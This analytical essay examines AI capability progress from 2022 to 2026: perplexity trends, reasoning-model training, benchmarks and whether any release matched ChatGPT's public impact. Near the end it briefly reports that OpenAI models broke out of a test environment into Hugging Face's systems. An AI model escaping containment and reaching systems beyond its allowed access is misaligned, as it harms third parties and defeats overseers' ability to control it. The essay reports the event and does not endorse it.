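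Even an accurate series would be hard to translate into capability. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind note that a low score does not prove a model accurate. A model can become very good at predicting common human mistakes. In caveats reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest error the data allows. He expects smaller reductions in error to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach that limit. A fall of 0.14 in 2026 may therefore reflect a much larger gain in ability than the same fall would have in 2022.

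### Three years of progress with little help from pretraining

Models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though their log-perplexity hardly changed. Much of the improvement came from reasoning models, which write out their working, often at length, before they answer.

OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described the training of its R1 model in January 2025. It started with an ordinary pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem. The program gives each attempt a reward, r, which might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the others:

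A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an A of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes an attempt's tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The model can learn which steps to take without being shown them. Habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failing approach become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, this kind of training alone raised a pretrained model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

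The method depends on the base model. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing, so pretraining has to produce a model that sometimes succeeds. Pachocki says GPT-4 could use written reasoning productively, and that this led OpenAI to train models specifically to do it.

Log-perplexity doesn't capture these gains for two reasons. OpenAI measures it on the base model, before reinforcement learning, so two products built on the same base have the same score. It also scores the model's immediate prediction of the next token, so the model can't work anything out first. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness.

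Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same objection from the point of view of a competitor. He compared OpenAI's log-perplexity figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score:

| Model | Log-perplexity of base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
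| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four but the second-lowest capability score. It scored ten points above GPT-4o because of better pretraining and whatever else OpenAI changed. The reasoning model o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o without any visible improvement in pretraining. IT之家 reports a smaller effect of the same kind in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

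The gains continued until the end of the flat period. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 four weeks earlier, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. But GPT-5.2's base model was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4's.

Models whose parameters anyone can download allow a more systematic comparison, because outsiders can measure their log-perplexity directly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that capability among reasoning models whose base models are equally good at prediction rises 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. The estimate changed little whether he measured log-perplexity on code, web text or a mixture, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's use of code alone. Ivanov is unsure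 whether the result applies to companies that keep their models private. If it does, roughly half of recent progress came from outside pretraining.

Pachocki, by contrast, thinks pretraining creates the intelligence and later stages only "elicit" abilities that the base model already has. Reinforcement learning does need a base model that sometimes succeeds. But a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts is of little use to someone who doesn't know which attempt was right. If training raises the success rate to 80%, that person has gained a new ability, even if the base model could already solve the problem occasionally.

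### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

Reasoning models did not obviously need a new architecture or principle of learning. DeepSeek built R1 on a transformer, and both reinforcement learning and having a model write out its reasoning steps were older ideas. OpenAI may have used something more original in o1, but DeepSeek matched much of o1's performance within four months, using methods that specialists already knew.

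They were not much of a new product form either. OpenAI put o1 in ChatGPT's existing chat window, where it took longer to answer.

The case is much stronger for a breakthrough in training recipe. GPT-4.5 is close to a test of whether scaling up the old recipe would have achieved the same result. By Karpathy's rule, it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, yet it scored below o1. A much larger model might have caught up, but GPT-4.5 was already too expensive for OpenAI to keep offering to developers.

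Some of the improvement came from another kind of scaling. Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, found that progress sped up at around the time reasoning models appeared. It cautions that, within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, used more computing power on each answer and had models write out their reasoning. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each change contributed. Once these methods existed, a company could improve its models by using more of them. That probably explains at least part of the improvement from o1 to o3.

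RLHF followed much the same pattern before ChatGPT. Researchers combined ideas that were already public into a method that did what a larger model had not, and laboratories then gradually improved it.

### Why pretraining improved again in 2026

In a footnote to his post, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI automating the research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

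*gw's Shortform* (2026), by gw, an anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a more specific version of this account. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of ordinary research and a large stock of unused computing power almost at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition. gw considers this the best explanation so far but doesn't claim to have proved it.

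If gw is right, the flat years and the steep year are part of one trend that OpenAI's difficulties interrupted. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2, log-perplexity fell by 0.15 in a little over three and a half years, or about 0.04 a year. That rate is higher than METR's figure for the earlier period but about a quarter of its figure for 2026.

Known methods could also produce a fall of this size. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the gap between a model's error and the lowest possible error shrinks roughly in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is computing power. The lowest possible error on OpenAI's code is unknown. If it is 0.3, the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 closes 23% of the gap and needs about six times as much computing power, or better methods worth the same amount. If it is 0.6, the fall closes 47% and needs about 60 times as much. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues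 estimate, two years of accumulated progress would cover either case. This is only a rough check, because DeepMind fitted the exponent to ordinary text, not code.

More computing power is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so most of these much stronger models took less than five times as many operations as GPT-4. A large part of the improvement must have come from better data, better pretraining methods and reinforcement learning.

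Microsoft's figures also suggest that efficiency mattered. MAI-2 Base has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 Nvidia processors in 38 days, Exame reports. The company claims its pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese model of the same kind, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. The range is wide, and the comparison is Microsoft's own. But a mixture of experts is an old idea, and a gain of this size could easily come from many refinements.

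Improvements often can't be credited to scale or ideas alone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts saves only 10% of the computing power in a small training run but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A company that adopted this design and then built a larger data centre would see its models improve faster than either step alone could explain. The LSTM experiments showed the same problem with the transformer.

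After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam relays this estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, but complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. AI assistance changes how quickly a company finds improvements, but these could be a thousand minor refinements or one new architecture, so the use of AI doesn't show whether any of them was a breakthrough.

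### Do other measures show the same jump?

The ECI and METR's tests measure finished models, so they include the effects of post-training. They therefore show whether models' abilities changed just as suddenly when log-perplexity fell.

On Epoch AI's own version of the index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. This rise of about 16 points a year is close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. The index rose faster once reasoning models appeared, but it did not accelerate again when pretraining sped up. One plausible explanation is that pretraining became the main source of progress just as the first large gains from reasoning were running out. The index may also be poorly suited to detecting such a change, because its scale depends on modelling choices and the strongest models already have nearly perfect scores on many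 older tests.

Even the 2024 acceleration appears in only three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming tasks on which a model has only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of task. If so, the other measures partly reflect what companies chose to train for.

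METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* explains that an update in early 2026 found a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. At a success rate of 80%, the horizon grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. At 50%, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers longer estimates unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described METR's growing difficulty in measuring the strongest models. The time horizon is therefore evidence of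 rapid progress up to early 2026, but it can't confirm the further acceleration in OpenAI's series.

Naam argues that these measures greatly overstate what models can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for research tasks inside their companies. At OpenAI, models completed tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. At Google the figure was about nine minutes. Projections from the capability index were 33 and 41 times too long. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist may do the same task in a tenth of the time. Another part arises because a test needs tasks that a program can mark. Reinforcement learning needs the same kind of task, so progress on these tests may be unusually fast.

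Naam's figures are more about how capable the models are than about what improved them, and they don't contradict the view that models became much better. But they make it harder to claim that an abrupt fall in log-perplexity brought an equally abrupt change in everyday usefulness. Similarly, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he continued to use mostly Claude Opus 5.5.

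### The mathematics results of late 2026

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved math problems for more than a year, and Pachocki says a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results". Mowshowitz believes the account but questions whether the lower log-perplexity caused the results, because almost everything about the models was improving at the same time.

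The most famous result is Anthropic's. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The proof was 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

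A Lean check is stronger evidence than most first announcements in mathematics. It almost rules out a gap in the argument, which is the usual reason claimed proofs of famous conjectures fail. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. For the Riemann Hypothesis this is manageable, because the statement is short even though the proof is enormous. However, the newsletter's report is second-hand, and a documented check by mathematicians with no connection to Anthropic would be more convincing than the excited experts it quotes.

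Results without a formal proof are less certain. According to The Next Web, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October 2026, many with Lean proofs, but warned that the others could contain errors. Specialists will need time to read them. Problem sets with known answers avoid this difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

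These results are strong evidence that the models' mathematical ability rose sharply in 2026. They are weaker evidence of a similar rise in other fields, because mathematics suits current training methods unusually well. A computer can check a proof and reward the model if it is correct, but no program can reliably check legal advice or a business plan.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported major results within a few months of each other, and Google soon followed, which counts against the idea that one company found a secret breakthrough. A single discovery could have reached all three, because researchers move between these companies and take ideas with them, but it seems more likely that each company improved similar methods and reached a similar level.

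### Did the jump need a new idea?

The jump from GPT-4 to the models of late 2026 probably needed at least one new training recipe. Without reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, OpenAI's only advance in the flat years would have been GPT-4.5. The evidence for a new architecture or learning principle is much weaker. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration to several years of research and investment, and in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra it credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI has commercial reasons to keep a major discovery quiet, but also reasons to publicize one.

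This weakens the argument that a fundamental breakthrough is needed. A large jump in capability can come from combining known ideas, then scaling and refining the result extensively. Someone could keep the premise by counting every such combination as a fundamental breakthrough, but breakthroughs in that sense have arrived every few years, so needing another one is not much of an obstacle.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little to rule out something more fundamental. A new principle of learning, a cleaner dataset and a larger computer could each produce the same fall in log-perplexity. OpenAI could help to separate these causes with an experiment like the one Gundlach and colleagues ran, by training a model with its 2023 recipe and its 2026 budget and publishing the score. A score close to 0.76 would mean that scale explains most of the acceleration. A score near 0.85 would mean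 that newer methods and data explain most of it, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether those were one large idea or hundreds of small ones unless OpenAI disclosed them.

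## Has any release since 2022 matched ChatGPT's public impact?

No release since 2022 has matched ChatGPT on all five measures of public impact, though several have beaten it on one. The table compares the main candidates. It includes Threads to show that adoption figures alone are weak evidence of public impact. A dash marks missing evidence.

| Release | Adoption | Search interest | News coverage | Surveys | Decisions and markets |
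|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 30–123 million users in two months | 49.5 million Wikipedia views in 2023 | AI articles up 6.4-fold | 58% of US adults aware after 3.5 months | Google's "code red", Microsoft's investment, New York's school block |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | ChatGPT use among US adults up from 14% to 18% during 2023 | — | Part of the same 6.4-fold rise | — | An open letter, but no pause |
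| Threads, July 2023 | 100 million sign-ups in under a week | — | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | — | — | — | 43% of US voters aware after 3.5 weeks | $589 billion off Nvidia's value in a day |
| ChatGPT's image generator, March 2025 | 130 million people made images in about nine days | — | — | — | — |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | No visible change in ChatGPT's growth | — | — | Positive views of AI 36% before, 32% after | — |
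| Coding agents, 2025–2026 | 35 million weekly users of OpenAI's work tools | — | — | — | OpenAI gave priority to business customers |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Invited organizations only | — | — | — | Emergency meetings in the US, UK and India |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ChatGPT up from 1 to 1.2 billion weekly users, cause unclear | — | — | — | Some robotics companies changed their plans |
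| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |

The search and news columns are nearly empty, so the comparison depends mostly on user numbers, surveys and decisions. Ryazanov and colleagues counted news articles about ChatGPT, but without similar counts for later releases, it is hard to say whether DeepSeek, for example, took up more of the news during its best week than ChatGPT did.

### GPT-4 and Threads

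GPT-4's public impact is hard to separate from ChatGPT's because OpenAI released it in the same chat window, for paying subscribers, on 14 March 2023. Pew's first survey of ChatGPT use, which began the day before, found that 14% of US adults had tried the chatbot. Later that year the figure was 18%, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), a modest rise for a period that included both GPT-4's release and ChatGPT's continuing fame.

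GPT-4 worried experts more than it excited new users. A week after its release, an open letter asked laboratories to pause training more powerful models for six months. Thousands of people, including well-known researchers, signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. GPT-4 was mainly a product of scale, and ifeng's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026) describes it as the model that confirmed how much pretraining at a larger scale could achieve.

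Threads reached 100 million sign-ups far faster than ChatGPT because Instagram users could join in one click, as Happy Mag's *ChatGPT just hit 1 billion monthly users* points out. Within weeks, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that more than half of those who had signed up had stopped using it.

Meta AI is a similar case. It reached a billion monthly users in 20 months by Meta's own count, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion, though OpenAI counts weekly users, which is a stricter standard. Meta had put its chatbot inside WhatsApp and Instagram, which billions of people already used. Hardly anyone describes Meta AI as a turning point for the technology, so speed of adoption reflects distribution as much as the public's response to a product.

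### DeepSeek and Nvidia's record loss

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, free to use or download. A week later, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the processors used to train AI models, closed down 16.86%. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company in history, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). ChatGPT caused no market shock of that size. The closest was in February 2023, when Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in a day after its new chatbot, Bard, made a mistake in an advertisement.

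Investors were reacting to the claim that DeepSeek had built R1 for only $6 million, a figure that Issues & Insights (2025) repeated. If strong models were that cheap, AI companies might not need so many Nvidia processors. But the figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, and left out earlier experiments and equipment. DeepSeek had published it in its December 2024 report on V3, where specialists could read it a month before the market fell. Nvidia's shares later recovered, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion.

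Many US voters heard of DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, but few became familiar with it. In mid-February, the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, asked 2,076 registered US voters about DeepSeek. Less than four weeks after R1's release, about 43% had heard of it, but only 7% called themselves familiar with it. By comparison, 58% of adults had heard of ChatGPT three and a half months after its release. The two surveys worded their questions differently, and registered voters tend to follow the news more than other adults do, so these figures may overstate how much faster awareness of DeepSeek spread.

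R1 used the new training method behind reasoning models, but OpenAI's o1 had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek added a very low price and let anyone download the model. R1 may well have sped up American laboratories' move towards models that reason before they answer. IBM credits it with pushing them in that direction, which can't be quite right, because o1 came first.

The public's response to o1 bears directly on whether another such release needs a breakthrough. Of all the releases since 2022, o1 has the best claim to a new method, but the public hardly noticed it and was shocked instead by a cheaper imitation.

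### The image generator and GPT-5

ChatGPT's image generator has the strongest claim to have beaten the original ChatGPT on adoption. OpenAI released it on 25 March 2025, and people filled social media with photographs redrawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Sam Altman said ChatGPT had gained a million users in one hour, compared with five days for its first million in 2022. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, reported that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images in about nine days.

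Most of these people already used ChatGPT, which had 400 million weekly users in February. They were trying a new feature, which takes much less persuasion than trying a new kind of product. OpenAI had also published images made by the same model, GPT-4o, in May 2024, ten months before most users could make their own. So the image generator was mainly a change in product form, with some refinement of a known method.

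GPT-5, which refined known methods and came in a familiar chat window, made almost no visible difference to survey results. YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025), an April poll, found that 36% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society. The share was 32% in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which ran from 8 to 11 August, starting the day after GPT-5's launch. Each poll has a margin of error of 3.9 points, so the difference could be chance. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) found that the share had fallen to 26% by January 2026. The fall from 36% is too large to dismiss as chance, but it took nine months, and no single release explains it.

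### Coding agents

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read and edit a project's files, run commands and fix their own errors. They spread through a series of updates in 2025 and 2026, so their impact can't be measured from a single launch day. Their makers combined the training methods behind reasoning models with a new kind of product, in which the user assigns a task instead of holding a conversation.

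By late 2026, Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tool for office tasks, had more than 35 million weekly users, ifeng reports. That is about 3% of the number who use ChatGPT. The audience is widening, though. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an OpenAI study that found the fastest growth among non-developers, including lawyers, recruiters and marketing staff, although their numbers were small to begin with.

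Anthropic's growth is another sign of demand for this kind of tool. Similarweb estimates that the Claude mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, according to The News in Data. Coding agents don't explain all of this growth, because most people don't program on a phone and Anthropic was constantly in the news that year.

Firms responded more strongly than the public. OpenAI made business customers a priority in late 2025 and has since narrowed the gap with Anthropic in that market, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). This commercial shift was large, but it took many months, and most people outside the affected jobs had no reason to notice it.

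### Claude Mythos Preview

Unlike Threads, Claude Mythos Preview had a large effect on governments but almost no users. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. Philenews' *AI Mythos* explains that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that Anthropic gave access only to invited organizations, which would use it to improve their defences. The model probably came from scaling up and refining known methods, though Anthropic discloses too little to be sure.

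That week, US Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called the heads of America's largest banks to an emergency meeting. According to Reporter.gr's *Στο μικροσκόπιο της Fed το AI «Mythos»*, the chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. Shares in cybersecurity companies had fallen the week before, when Fortune reported on a draft of Anthropic's announcement.

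Other governments followed within days. To Vima's *Τι είναι και τι θέλει το Mythos* (2026) describes unscheduled meetings at the Bank of England and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and a meeting of ministries in India that ordered precautions for the financial sector. European Commission officials met Anthropic at least three times to ask for access, without success. In April, Canada's banking regulator emailed banks' technology chiefs a warning that named Mythos, according to Stanciuc's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (2026).

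Mythos also dominated much of the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the BBC that ministers at least knew the location and size of the Strait of Hormuz, whereas Mythos was a complete unknown (relayed in Antena 3's *Miniștri de finanțe și bancheri de top sunt îngrijorați*). In June, the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, called Mythos "just the beginning" (Stan, 2026, *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*).

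ChatGPT produced nothing like this in its first months, when the clearest public decision was a school department blocking it. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the New York Times that Mythos was China's second wake-up call after ChatGPT. He is one of the few specialists to compare the two directly, though he was talking only about China's government.

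Many officials reacted to secondhand accounts of Mythos. The Federal Reserve itself had no access to the model for at least three months after the April meeting, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested it and found a clear advance over earlier models, especially in multi-step attacks, but could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Some experts suspected that publicity had inflated the alarm.

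The public knew about Mythos only from newspaper reports. In a Caltech survey, 47% of registered US voters had heard of Anthropic, compared with 74% for OpenAI and 96% for Google. Awareness of Mythos itself was probably lower than awareness of Anthropic.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI made much larger claims for GPT-6 Astra than it had for ChatGPT. At a press briefing for the September 2026 launch, Greg Brockman suggested that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited number of organizations, then to paying subscribers. At launch it had announced no access for people on the free plan, so most ChatGPT users could not try OpenAI's best model.

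GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, again for paying customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasizes lower costs, cleaner code and better slides and spreadsheets. On one test of professional work, Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. These gains are useful to businesses but unlikely to excite the general public.

As far as OpenAI has disclosed, both models came from years of work on known methods. ChatGPT had no close rival in 2022, but on the day GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it by 65 points to 62 on a widely used index of model quality, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). ChatGPT's effects took months to measure, so it is too early to judge what GPT-6.2 Astra will change.

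### From 100 million to 1.2 billion weekly users

ChatGPT itself has grown a great deal since 2022. These figures come from OpenAI, as reported by ifeng, The Korea Times and The News in Data. The monthly gains are approximate because most of the dates give only the month.

| Date | Weekly users | Average monthly gain since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | — |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 11 million |
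| December 2024 | 300 million | 25 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 50 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 50 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 25 million |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 17 million |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Over 100 million |

OpenAI released the image generator and GPT-5 between February and October 2025. ChatGPT grew at about the same rate over those eight months as in the two months before, so neither release seems to have changed the trend, although an eight-month average could hide a short burst of growth. Growth then slowed, and OpenAI reached a billion users later than planned because of stronger competition, according to US media reports cited by The Korea Times.

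The last row covers the weeks around GPT-6 Astra's release and looks like an exception, but most users didn't have Astra. OpenAI also described the figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", so it may include people who use only its other products. The August milestone is just as loosely defined. A jump of 200 million in under two months would be remarkable, and confirming it would require consistent monthly counts from OpenAI.

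Surveys also show gradual growth. Pew found that the share of US adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, though it changed the question before the last survey. In the final year, use rose only from 58% to 61% among adults under 30, but from 25% to 37% among people aged 50 to 64 and from 10% to 19% among those over 65. Most of the new users were older people, who often adopt successful technologies later than the young.

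Pew Research Center found that chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, with 24% using one every day. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) suggests even wider use. In late 2025, 60% of its 5,660 respondents had used an AI service in the past week. But Epoch AI ran its survey online and asked about AI services in general, not only chatbots, so the two results don't directly conflict.

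People also use chatbots for more purposes than before. WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* reports a poll by the health research group KFF, which found that 29% of Americans ask AI for health advice at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. Some uses remain rare, though. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of US adults asked a chatbot about the 2026 elections.

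### "ChatGPT moments" for music, video and robots

Companies and commentators have announced new "ChatGPT moments" almost since the first one. By April 2024, they had applied the phrase to humanoid robots, Tesla's self-driving cars, the music generators Suno and Udio, and OpenAI's video generator, Sora. The Algorithmic Bridge found that search interest in all of them was "negligible" and concluded that only ChatGPT was having such a moment. In its view, writers used the comparison because it attracted clicks.

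That check was informal and a little unfair, since almost anything plotted beside ChatGPT on Google Trends' relative scale will look tiny. Still, a product with ChatGPT's impact would not have been almost invisible on the chart.

A "ChatGPT moment" has been announced most often for robots. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2025 that it was "just around the corner", and a year later that it was "nearly here". O’Connor, in *When robots meet commercial reality*, thinks the wait will be much longer if Huang means adoption as rapid as ChatGPT's.

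Robot makers usually use "ChatGPT moment" to mean a technical milestone. Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree, defines it as the point when robots can complete 80% of the tasks people give them in 80% of unfamiliar places, according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*. The chairman of ACE Robotics, another Chinese firm, expects the moment by the end of 2027 but thinks wide commercial use will take another four or five years (ARY News' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026)). The milestone would then arrive without the public response, almost the opposite of 2022, when the response to ChatGPT surprised people who thought its technology was nothing special.

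The technical case is stronger than it was in 2024. ifeng reports that GPT-6 Astra could direct robot arms from camera images without special training for the task. In one set of 16 tasks on real robots, the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months later. Some robotics companies have responded by leaving high-level decisions to general models and focusing on fast motor control.

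Even the better result is about half of what Wang's definition requires. Few people have encountered a useful humanoid robot. Manufacturers shipped just over 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and more than 85% of deployments were for performances, education, data collection or guided tours, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots' 'ChatGPT moment' could come by 2027*.

### Did 2026 as a whole match 2022?

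Someone could accept all of this and still argue against comparing single releases, because the steady run of models and incidents in 2026 may together have changed as much as ChatGPT did.

The argument is persuasive in the case of governments. The April meetings support it, and after two Anthropic models were shut down in June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared reliance on a few AI models to the risks behind the 2008 financial crisis (Stan (2026), in *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). In September, Altman spoke about human control of AI at the UN Security Council, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, according to Free Press Journal. The 2023 open letter had asked for a pause without success. By November 2026, OpenAI was proposing limits on how intelligent AI systems should become relative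 to people.

The case is weaker for financial markets. The largest shock since 2022 was Nvidia's loss of market value in January 2025, and the fall in cybersecurity shares before the Mythos announcement was much narrower.

Public opinion about AI was gloomy in early 2026, but the Pew and Quinnipiac polls can't show that the events of that year changed people's minds, because both came before Mythos and everything that followed. In Pew's survey, conducted in February, 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive one, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac University (2026), published in March, found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

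The evidence of a change after ChatGPT is better. In earlier Pew surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The decline in YouGov's polls was similar in size, at ten points in nine months, but all of it had happened by January 2026.

The answer for adoption depends on whether one counts users gained or percentage growth. ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users between February and September 2026, three times as many as in its first year. But that increased its user base by a third, and people already knew the product, whereas in 2022 it started from zero.

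Comparing a whole year with one release also favours the year. A fair comparison would set 2026 against 2023, which included GPT-4, the open letter and the rush by rival companies to release chatbots. 2026 probably had a larger effect on governments, while 2023 probably did more to change what ordinary people knew and thought about AI.

Two of the events that most alarmed officials and companies in 2026 did not involve a public release. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Standart reports that the breach was caused mainly by an internal research model OpenAI had never intended to release.

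## Could a release have that impact without a breakthrough in the model?

Models became far more capable between 2022 and 2026, but no release matched ChatGPT's public impact. The public's response to a release depends on several factors besides the model's abilities, and most have little to do with whether the developer found a new method.

### First contact happens once

In late 2022, many people had their first useful conversation with a machine, and a better chatbot can't give them that experience again. For decades the best-known goal in AI was the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its written conversation from a person's. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that chatbots had passed the popular version of the test and that "not much about the world changed".

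Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* estimates that 62% of Americans used generative AI, at work or in their own lives, in May 2026. New users are still joining, but gradually. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people over 35 send a growing share of ChatGPT messages in nearly every country, and parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania are catching up with the early adopters. Most of these new users had years to hear about chatbots before trying one.

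This limit applies more to chatbots than to AI in general. Someone who has used ChatGPT for four years has probably never had a robot clear the table, so a new kind of product could still be people's first contact with that kind of AI.

### Small steps and easy questions

Frequent releases can split a large improvement into steps that nobody finds remarkable. On the capability index that Kaplan used, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier, but anyone who used every new model had already seen most of that gain with o1.

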